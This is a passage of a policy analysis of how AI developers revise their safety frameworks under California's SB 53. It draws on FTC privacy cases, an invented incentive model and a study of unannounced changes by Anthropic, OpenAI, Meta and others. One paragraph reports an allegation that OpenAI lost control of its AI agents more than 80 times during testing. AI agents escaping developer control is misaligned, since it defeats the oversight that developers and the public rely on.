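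A firm that has already made a strict promise may also face criticism for withdrawing it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. When the company rewrote the policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had broken promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". The person who led the rewrite replied to this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but that readers could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

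The misunderstanding suggests that a firm can get more credit for a promise than its wording justifies. Most customers will never read a framework closely enough to distinguish a strict commitment from one that merely sounds strict. The Assembly committee warned of a similar problem with the reports developers publish alongside their models. These vary so much in detail that readers can wrongly conclude that some models are safer than others. If impressive but vague wording earns nearly as much trust as an exact promise, a firm loses little by choosing the vague wording.

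A more general reply to the point about value is that a firm that benefits from strict promises will keep adding them until the next one would bring almost no net benefit. The firm would then lose almost nothing by removing the last one, even if its promises as a whole are worth a great deal, so a small penalty can be enough to make it retreat slightly.

Public anger at a firm for weakening its commitments helps protect the promises firms have already made, but it also gives every firm a reason to be careful about making new ones. A developer that watched the reaction to Anthropic's revision might commit to little in its first framework and add more later.

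### Anthropic's contrary claim

Anthropic thinks SB 53 pushes in the opposite direction. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic warned that developers could otherwise face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Shortly before the Act took effect, it said the law ensures that developers' existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies.

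The claim is most convincing for the practices that the statute requires. Anthropic was referring to transparency practices that responsible developers already followed, such as publishing a framework and reporting test results with each release. Large developers and their rivals can no longer drop these to save time or money. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a law that makes competitors do what it already does, but the argument does not depend on its motives.

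It is weaker for what a framework promises. A developer can still amend its framework to drop a commitment to outside testing. It must publish and justify material changes, so it can't do this secretly, but the change can be easy to miss because nobody has to mark what changed.

The law also requires competitors to publish frameworks but lets them make different promises. A developer with a lax framework has less work to do before each release than one with a strict framework, and is less likely to be penalized. SB 53 could therefore keep firms publishing while giving them a new reason to promise less. Judging its overall effect would require comparing the frameworks firms write under the law with those they would have written without it, under the same competitive pressure. Comparing them with the strictest framework ever published would make the law look worse than it is.

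### An invented illustration

A small model shows when the incentive would matter. All of its numbers are invented. A firm chooses the strictness of its framework, *s*, and its vagueness, *v*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants the highest possible payoff, in millions of dollars:

*b*(1 − *βv*)*s* − *ks*²/2 − *d*(1 − *v*)*Frs*

- *b*(1 − *βv*)*s* is the value of the promise to the firm, through customers, staff and investors. A clear promise of full strictness is worth *b* = 10, and complete vagueness destroys a share *β* = 0.3 of the value.
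- *ks*²/2 is the cost of complying, with *k* = 10. It rises faster than strictness does, on the assumption that firms make the cheap promises first.
- *d*(1 − *v*)*Frs* is the expected penalty. The risk of a breach is *r* = 0.2 for the strictest framework and proportionally lower for weaker ones. If the text is clear, the state can prove a breach with probability *d* = 0.5. If the text is completely vague, it can never prove one. *F* is the cost to the firm of a proven breach.

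With no penalty, vagueness only destroys value, so the firm writes clearly. It raises strictness until a further increase would cost as much as it earns, at *s* = 1. A penalty makes each unit of strictness less profitable, so with clear text and these numbers, the best strictness falls to 1 − *F*/100.

| Cost of a proven breach (*F*) | Best strictness if the text is clear | What the firm prefers |
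|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.00 | Clear text, strictness 1.00 |
| $1 million | 0.99 | Clear text, strictness 0.99 |
| $10 million | 0.90 | Clear text, strictness 0.90 |
| $30 million | 0.70 | No preference between clear and vague text |
| $50 million | 0.50 | Completely vague text, strictness 0.70 |

In the $10 million row, a firm that lowers strictness from 1 to 0.9 loses $1 million of the promise's value but saves $950,000 in compliance costs, a net loss of only $50,000. It also saves $100,000 in expected penalties, so it ends up $50,000 ahead.

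The firm decides separately how vague to make its promise. With complete vagueness, it loses 30% of the promise's value, or 3*s*, but avoids an expected penalty of 0.1*Fs*, so it gains when *F* is above 30. Both amounts grow in proportion to *v*, so the firm has no reason to choose partial vagueness and switches from complete clarity to complete vagueness at that threshold. A real firm would more likely make only the clauses that most worried its lawyers vague.

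Once the text is completely vague, the penalty no longer affects the firm, because the state could never collect it. The firm sets strictness at 0.7 because the promise has lost 30% of its value, and it would choose the same text if the penalty were $500 million. If the law forced the firm to write clearly, a $50 million penalty would lower strictness to 0.5. The vague promise is therefore nominally stricter in this case, but nobody can enforce it.

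#### What small fines imply

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation corresponds to *F* = 1. The firm lowers its strictness by 1%, because the expected penalty is about $99,000 and the promise is worth $9.9 million. If the fine were the only cost of a breach, the incentive argument would be right about the direction of the effect, but the effect would hardly matter. The effect would be even smaller for a bigger company. If both *b* and *k* were ten times larger, the firm would choose a strictness of 0.999 and would not prefer vagueness until a breach cost $300 million.

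The argument matters only if a breach has other costs that depend on the commitment's wording. Another $9 million in legal fees and lost contracts would bring the firm in the original example down to 0.9, and a further $20 million would bring it to the point where vagueness becomes worthwhile. Fines alone could have a similar effect, since they could reach $10 million if a court counted ten violations.

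The results also depend heavily on how readers and judges treat vague wording:

- If customers barely notice vagueness, so that it destroys only 10% of the promise's value, the firm prefers vague text once a breach costs more than $10 million.
- If vagueness only halves the chance of proof, the firm does not prefer it until a breach costs $60 million. The Eli Lilly case points towards partial protection of this kind.

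The model's most important simplification is that it treats the risk of breach as fixed. A real firm could respond to a higher penalty by training its staff better and checking its own work. If that reduced *r* from 0.2 to 0.05, the firm facing a $50 million cost would write clearly again, with a strictness of 0.875. Legislators presumably hope for this response, though the model leaves out the cost of the extra care.

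Competition can weaken a framework even without a penalty. If closer rivals made every delay twice as harmful to the firm, *k* would rise from 10 to 20 and the firm would choose a strictness of 0.5 even with *F* at zero. In the original example, a firm with a clear text chooses a strictness that low only when the penalty reaches $50 million. Anthropic wants the law to counteract this competitive pressure, but a duty to publish would help only if it made weak promises more embarrassing or strict ones more valuable.

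### Weaker text and safer conduct

Public safety depends on the protection a firm actually delivers, but the model measures only the firm's promises. Suppose a developer promises protection of strictness 1.0 but delivers it for only 40% of its AI models. Its average protection is 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40. If another developer promises only 0.7 but delivers it for 90% of its models, its average is 0.63, so the public is safer under the weaker framework.

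A penalty for breaking its word could turn the first developer into the second. The company might delete the promises it had never taken seriously and start keeping the others. Someone who compared the two versions of its framework would see only the deletions.

But weaker text can just as easily accompany worse conduct. If the company deleted the promises and still kept the rest only 40% of the time, its average protection would fall to 0.28. The comparison also assumes that a broken promise provides no protection. If a developer that broke its promise still delivered half of the promised protection, the strict framework would provide slightly more protection on average, at 0.70 against 0.665. Averages can mislead too, because companies may be most tempted to skimp on safeguards for their most capable models, where safeguards take the most time and matter the most.

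Recent disputes concern this difference between text and conduct. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If the allegations are right, OpenAI's assurances were stronger than its practice. By contrast, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy argues that removing some strict requirements would improve the company's safety work. Neither account is neutral, since one comes from a party to a lawsuit and the other from someone defending their own rewrite.

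Outsiders can read a company's framework, but they rarely have the records that would show how often the company follows it. Even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get those records. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a little publicly available information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

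## Changing a commitment after publishing it

A firm that has to follow its own published rules can escape one of them by amending it. How much the amendment matters depends on three questions:

- Does it alter what the firm has to do? If a developer promises four weeks of outside testing, rewriting this as "28 days" changes nothing, but "two weeks" is a material change.
- Does it apply to things the firm has already done? The shorter period might cover only models the developer has yet to train, or also one that is already waiting for its test.
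- Can a reader learn of it? The developer might announce the shorter period, or simply put a new file on its website.

### Data collected under an old policy

In 2004, the FTC brought its first case over a change of privacy policy, against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2004), parents who bought from Gateway's website gave their names, addresses and phone numbers, and their children's ages and gender. Gateway promised not to sell, rent or lend this information without their explicit consent, and to notify them of any material change in how it used the information so that they could opt out.

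In April 2003 Gateway began renting the information to marketers anyway. On June 20 it posted a new policy that allowed the practice, but it did nothing to alert existing customers, and it kept renting out data it had collected under the old policy. It stopped around July 1. The FTC made three separate charges:

- Gateway deceived customers by renting out data that it had promised not to rent.
- It acted unfairly by applying the new policy to data it had already collected.
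- It deceived customers again by failing to notify them of the change after promising that it would.

If a firm kept every promise until the day it changed its policy, and had never promised notice of a change, only the unfairness charge would work against it. The injury did not have to be severe, and in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) it consists of unwanted mail and telemarketing calls.

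Gateway settled without admitting a violation. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2004) barred it from applying a future material change to data collected before the change unless the affected customers opted in, a stricter requirement than the opt-out it had originally offered. It could still set new terms for new customers.

The agency went further in 2023 with Vitagene, a seller of DNA test kits that had renamed itself 1Health.io. Until April 2020, Vitagene's policy let it share customers' personal information only in limited circumstances, for example with their doctors or the laboratory that analysed their samples. It then posted new policies that let it share the information with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers. The new policies applied to everyone who had ever bought a kit, but Vitagene did not contact its earlier customers or ask for their consent.

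The FTC's *Complaint* against Vitagene charged the company with unfairly *adopting* new terms, although it had not yet shared any data under them. The FTC noted that Vitagene could start sharing at any time without further notice. It brought the charge even though Vitagene had reserved the right to change its policy whenever it liked and had written that anyone who used its services after a change would be agreeing to it. Anthropic has also always reserved the right to revise its safety commitments. If the FTC is right about Vitagene, such a clause does not excuse every revision.

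The final order required Vitagene to pay $75,000 and also settled allegations of lax security and broken promises to delete data. According to the FTC, Vitagene now needs customers' express consent to share their health data, whether they supplied it before or after the 2020 changes.

In February 2024, the FTC warned in a post on its technology blog, *AI (and other) Companies*, that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. The FTC explained that AI developers always want more data and that their own users are often the easiest source. Existing privacy promises may prevent a company from using that data, so it might be tempted to rewrite them without drawing attention to the change. The agency said it may be unlawful to start training AI on customers' data and inform them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". It added that customers often cannot easily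 switch to another service.

The legal basis for this rule is weaker than the FTC's language suggests. When it announced the Vitagene settlement, the FTC said that the law "prohibits companies from unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data". But Gateway and Vitagene both settled, so no court ruled on that theory in either case. A blog post also creates no new legal duty. Nor does the rule automatically extend to areas with their own privacy statutes. When a commenter asked whether Gateway's consent requirement would affect the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial privacy, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret or alter that law.

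### A model already trained

Some AI developers store their users' conversations, and the FTC's rule on data already collected applies to these in the same way as to Gateway's customer lists. Safety frameworks, however, are mainly about models, and it is less obvious what should count as the equivalent of data already collected.

The closest match to the Gateway case is probably a model that customers already use. Suppose a developer promises to screen a model's conversations for weapons-related requests, and a hospital or software company builds a product on that model partly because of the promise. If the developer later drops the screening, the customer is in much the same position as the parents who bought from Gateway, because it relied on the old terms and would have to spend time and money to leave. The FTC could call that an injury the customer could not reasonably avoid, although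 a large business with a negotiated contract would get less sympathy than a parent buying a reading course.

A developer may be more tempted to change its rules when it has trained a model but not yet released it, because it has already spent the money and seen the test results. If those results put the model over a capability threshold, raising the threshold is much like changing the rules of a game after it has been played. But nobody outside the company has given it anything for the model yet. Future customers will choose the model under the new rules, and can read them first if the developer has published them.

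The FTC could still argue that the change was unfair to the public, since nobody can opt out of a biological attack. It would have to show that the change was likely to cause substantial injury, though judging by the Vitagene case, it need not wait until the harm happens. But Vitagene could have caused the harm just by doing what its new policy allowed, whereas a weaker safety test leads to disaster only if the model really is dangerous, someone misuses it and the other safeguards fail. The FTC would find it very difficult to prove that one amendment made such a disaster likely.

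The remedy is also harder to apply to safety commitments. Gateway could leave its old customers under the old terms and ask each of them for consent. A developer could judge each model by the framework in force when its training began, but it could hardly ask everyone who might be harmed to consent to a departure from that framework. Freezing the rules would also sometimes reduce safety, because a developer that found a better test partway through a project would have to keep using the worse one. A sensible version would therefore block only changes that lower protection, and someone would have to decide which changes do.

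SB 53 has no such restriction. It requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, and it does not distinguish between models trained before and after an amendment. A developer can therefore loosen a threshold and apply the new one to a model it has already tested. Of the situations considered here, the FTC's rule fits stored conversations best and the unreleased model worst, even though a late change could matter most to public safety in the case of the unreleased model.

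### Changing the rule on release day

In a hypothetical case, a developer's published framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. On March 1, its executives approve a written amendment making the outside test optional, and the company releases a model without outside testing. It publishes the amended framework, with a justification, on March 30.

Publishing on March 30 appears to meet SB 53's 30-day deadline, which most naturally runs from the date of the change. But the Act does not specify which version the developer had to follow on March 1, when the amended framework existed and the public could see only the old one.

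The developer would argue that it had to follow the amended version. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a framework as "documented" protocols, and a document can exist before anyone publishes it. The bill also lets developers publish a modification after making it, which suggests that the legislature expected them to use the amended framework in the meantime.

The Attorney General would point to the main duty in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. All four verbs have the same object, so the framework a developer complies with should be the one it has published. On this reading, the developer has 30 days to prepare a document for publication and may not rely on the new rule until it publishes. The developer's reading seems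 to fit the words better, while the state's fits the law's purpose of letting the public see what firms have promised. The instruction to construe the Act liberally helps the state, but it might not be enough.

Other parts of the statute limit what the developer can do:

- The amendment has to exist in writing before the release. If the executives merely agreed among themselves to skip the test, or wrote the amendment on March 2, the old framework was probably still in force and the release broke it.
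- The transparency report due by release day must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The public should therefore learn on March 1 that no outside laboratory tested the model, though not that the developer has changed its rule.
- The developer may not mislead the public about its compliance. If it announced on March 1 that it had followed its framework, readers would assume that it meant the published one. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would be hard to claim, since the company knew it had changed the rule that day.
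- The framework has to cover how the developer updates it. If the old version promised to publish amendments before they took effect, releasing the model on March 1 would break that promise. A developer can avoid this problem by making no such promise.

An alert reader might discover the gap on release day by comparing the transparency report with the framework on the company's website. If the gap does not appear in the report, perhaps because the amendment concerned an internal safeguard, the reader might have to wait until March 30 to discover it.

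Deception law is stricter about the delay. Gateway changed its practice in April 2003 but didn't change its policy until June, and the FTC treated the promise that remained on the website as still in force. In this example, the developer's website would promise a test for nearly a month after the developer stopped requiring it. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers' choices.

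A regulator would learn of a change much sooner under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) says the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, along with a changelog of how and why it changed. A model could still reach the public before the office receives the update.

### How many changes go unannounced

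Publishing an amended framework does not help much if readers cannot find the amendment. In the same September 2026 study, Zhu measured how often that happens. Zhu gathered every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, and any explanations the developers gave for their revisions. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, covering 710 commitments. A commitment that survived several revisions could count more than once.

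The coding had four steps:

1. Find the commitments. Any sentence in which a developer commits itself to a practice counts, from "must" down to "may". A plain statement such as "we test every model" counts as a commitment of the strongest kind.
2. Match each commitment to its counterpart in the next version, and record whether the developer kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Also record any new commitments.
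3. Decide whether a change is material. It is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger or threshold, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.
4. Read the developer's own account of the revision, and ask whether someone who read nothing else would learn of the change.

Zhu called a change *announced* if the account identified the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that included it, and made the direction of the change clear. A change was *partially announced* if the account identified the commitment or its group but not the direction. For instance, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve, but its changelog referred only to "adjusting the update cadence". A change was *silent* if the account did not point to it at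 all.

These categories give two rates. The strict one counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient one does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI published the first revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 with a twelve-item changelog. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 were partially announced and 10 were unannounced. The lenient rate counts only the unannounced changes and is 24% (10 of 42), while the strict rate also counts the partially announced ones and is 57% (24 of 42).

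OpenAI announced a rather unflattering change that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. But it did not mention dropping its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. The new version has only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation.

Zhu could calculate the rates for eight revisions by six developers:

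| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
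| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left these revisions out of the rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

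Which rate to use depends on how much checking one expects of a reader. The strict rate counts changes that someone relying entirely on the developer's account would miss or misunderstand. A more careful reader who sees that Microsoft adjusted its update schedule can compare the two versions to find out how, so the lenient rate is a better guide to what such a reader would miss. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, 49% were silent on the strict measure and 20% on the lenient one.

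#### Lists, long explanations and redlines

Developers that wrote a narrative explanation had a strict rate of 70%, compared with 61% for those that listed their changes, but the comparison covers only eight revisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company had loosened some of its commitments, but 27 of the 86 changes were still silent on the lenient measure. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

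Anthropic was also the only developer to publish redlines, copies of a document with every change from the previous version marked. It published them for five revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. On the strict measure, a reader who saw only Anthropic's other notes on that revision would have missed two of them. But a redline marks a corrected date as prominently as a weaker safeguard, so readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter.

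#### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed existing commitments in 306 cases. In 230 of these (75%), they weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any single developer is left out. Zhu counted a change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

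Zhu's counts imply that developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of their earlier commitments, strengthened about 14% and left the remaining 43% materially unchanged. The 75% figure therefore does not mean that three-quarters of each framework became weaker. It also leaves out the 173 new commitments that developers added. A simple count cannot show whether these additions made up for the losses, because it gives a promise to pause development the same weight as a promise to hold a meeting.

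Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's test gives a 2.2% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. This figure is probably too low because the test treats every change as independent, while changes within one revision share an author and a changelog. However, the gap ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions.

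On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears. Developers failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The difference comes mostly from partial announcements, which mention a change but leave its direction unclear. These account for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an illustration. It removed the illustration while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

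That pattern can arise without any intent to mislead, and Zhu does not infer one. The people who write a changelog may describe the new parts of the framework more fully because they are proud of them. The effect is the same for a reader trying to work out whether a promise still holds.

#### Before and after SB 53

Silence did not fall after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before then and 67% for the five completed afterwards, while the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. This is very weak evidence of the law's effect, because the two groups contain mostly different companies and the two developers in both moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

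There was also little reason to expect a fall, since a company can use general terms in the justification that SB 53 requires. The law may not cover some of the revised documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate governance documents alongside their main policies.

#### How reliable the figures are

Language models did most of the coding, and Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model made the first pass using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes all of these models.

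The models' coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on their direction, but agreement was much lower on whether a developer had announced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two models that coded the sample scored about 0.6 on this question. Researchers using this scale conventionally require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partially announced, which affects the strict rate.

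The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is more robust, but both rates depend on one person's rules about what counts as telling the reader.

Zhu also did not measure privacy policies, bank disclosures or any other regulated documents in the same way, so nobody can tell from these figures whether AI developers are quieter about their revisions than other firms.

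### New text under an old version number

A reader who knows that a framework has changed can at least compare the two versions. Zhu also found nine cases where a developer replaced a file without changing the version number. Eight made no material difference. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed some garbled text.

The ninth was version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which Meta published in February 2025 and by late March had replaced with a different text under the same version number. Meta deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. In the condition for withholding a model, it replaced a reference to a catastrophic outcome with one to a threat scenario. Two people could therefore each read a copy of version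 1.1 correctly and disagree about what Meta had promised.

A large developer that made a material change like this to its SB 53 framework today would have to justify it publicly. But the Act does not require developers to change the version number or keep old versions online. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. By the time Zhu looked, Anthropic had removed the first three from the website that hosts the framework, so readers could see what the company said it had changed but could not check this against the earlier versions. Zhu recovered fourteen other files from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, but could not retrieve those three.

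## Promising less

A promise rules out some of a firm's options. "We never give out customers' addresses" rules out giving them to anyone, even a courier. If the firm changes this to "we give addresses only to couriers", the new promise is weaker because it allows something the old one ruled out. A revision can also rule out something new, so it can weaken a document in one place and strengthen it in another.

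A weaker promise may also be a more accurate one. If the firm had been giving addresses to couriers all along, its customers lose no actual protection and now know what happens to their data. They do lose protection if the firm starts only after the revision. The wording changes in the same way in both cases, so a reader has to know what the firm was doing before to tell them apart.

Past conduct is less useful for judging a promise about something that has not happened yet. Suppose a developer drops a promise to stop training if its models become too dangerous. Critics can say that this makes a disaster more likely, and defenders can say that the developer would never have stopped anyway. Neither side can cite a time when the developer had to choose whether to stop.

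### Silence and permission in privacy policies

Websites generally disclosed more about privacy after the FTC began bringing deception cases, even though a site that posts no privacy policy faces little risk under deception law. In *Privacy Online*, a 1998 report to Congress, the FTC found that only 14% of 674 commercial websites told visitors anything about how they used personal data, and about 2% had a comprehensive policy. A Georgetown University survey in 1999 found at least one such disclosure on 66% of busy commercial sites. In the FTC's own survey in 2000, the figure was 88%.

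The jump from 14% exaggerates the change, because the 1998 sample included many small sites and the later surveys covered only sites with substantial traffic. The rise from 66% to 88% is a fairer comparison. It came soon after the FTC's first privacy cases, but the agency was also considering whether to ask Congress for a privacy law, and firms that hoped to avoid one had a good reason to post something. Most websites in the later surveys posted a policy despite the risk of a deception case, but the surveys can't show how many more would have done so without that risk.

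The policies websites posted often promised little. The 2000 survey checked for notice of what a site collected, choice over how it used the data, access to one's own data, and security. Among randomly chosen sites that collected personal data, only 20% offered all four at least in part. A site would have scored badly without deceiving anyone if it had truthfully said that it sold visitors' details and gave them no way to object.

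Since July 2004, California's Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and comply with it. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties that may receive it, but the Act does not limit either. SB 53 has much the same structure. Nearly every large website now has a privacy policy, but because California requires one, this is not evidence of how firms respond to deception law alone.

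In *Understanding Privacy Policies* (2016), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor at New York University, coded 261 privacy policies from seven online markets and compared them with guidelines that the FTC had issued in 2012. The average policy complied with 39% of the guidelines, and she found no sign that firms were adopting them more widely over time. Policies also differed between markets. Adult sites gave clearer notice and shared less data, while cloud computing firms had stricter security terms. She concluded that market forces shaped the policies more than the guidelines did.

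This fits the prediction that firms will write permissive but true statements, though it doesn't show that enforcement caused them to. The guidelines were recommendations, so a firm could ignore them without breaking any promise, and many firms presumably wanted the data whatever the FTC did. Showing an effect of enforcement would require comparable policies from before the FTC's first cases, but few sites had a policy then.

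Retreats by individual firms are easier to date. In July 2000, the FTC sued Toysmart for putting its customer list up for sale. By early September, Amazon had told its customers that their information would be among the assets transferred if another company bought Amazon. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Amazon learned from the Toysmart case. Amazon's new text was weaker but more accurate about what happens to customer records when a company is sold.

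### Release rules at OpenAI and Meta

AI developers have loosened their commitments too. About three-quarters of the material changes Zhu counted to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The most important of these changes concern whether a developer may train or release a dangerous model at all.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or below. The April 2025 revision still required adequate safeguards before OpenAI released a model with high capability in a dangerous field. But if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements".

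OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the same revision, it introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and the evidence that they work.

The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, withholding a similar one protects few people. But several developers can reason this way in turn. If a rival releases a model with half the usual protection, OpenAI can reduce its own to slightly more than half and still be more protective than the rival. A third firm can then cite them both to justify lowering its own. The condition about overall risk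 should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether its adjustment meets that condition.

Meta's framework of February 2025 had a blunter rule for a model in its high-risk category: "Do not release". Meta would restrict the model to a small research team while it worked on mitigations. Under version 2, from 2026, Meta would release such a model with mitigations in place. The change in practice may be smaller than the change in wording, since the old rule also allowed release once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. The size of the change depends on how much the mitigations have to achieve, which Meta's own staff judge under both versions.

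OpenAI adopted its clause about five months before SB 53 became law, so the Act's penalties did not yet exist. Meta's change came after the Act took effect, but much else had happened by then, including another year of competition.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most disputed change is Anthropic's. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, explicitly committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale, meaning to train more capable models, outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz).

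The exception to this rule was very narrow at first. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rival no longer had to be malicious. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

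Smaller revisions in 2025 also affected the rule. Anthropic had grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and had committed to work out the tests for each new level by the time its models reached the one before. According to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.1 dropped this commitment in March as needlessly complex. In May, the company activated its third level, ASL-3, for the first time. That month, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats at that level depended little on stolen weights.

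The rule was also less automatic than many people assumed. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The company would have to pause only if those interim measures also failed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective on February 24, removed the general rule. Safeguards that the company had once treated as conditions for going ahead became recommendations for the whole industry. These include security strong enough to resist theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states the position plainly: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

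- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

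The new policy therefore no longer rules out training or releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the industry needs, as long as neither situation applies. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now allowed to be the first to cross a threshold, whereas under version 2 it could lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed it or was about to. But the company did not reduce any existing protection. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

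#### The versions since

None of the four revisions between April and July 2026 restored the general rule. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and in the current text it says that it "would strongly consider pausing". Neither statement rules out any action, since a firm can strongly consider pausing and then carry on.

The definition of "highly capable" also changed, and both remaining promises to delay depend on it. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. In version 3.0, the second test was whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

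Version 3.4 then dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, but Anthropic says this would not count. It argues that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process. That position is reasonable, and it also means the company could automate a lot of its research before either promise to delay applied.

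### What Anthropic added

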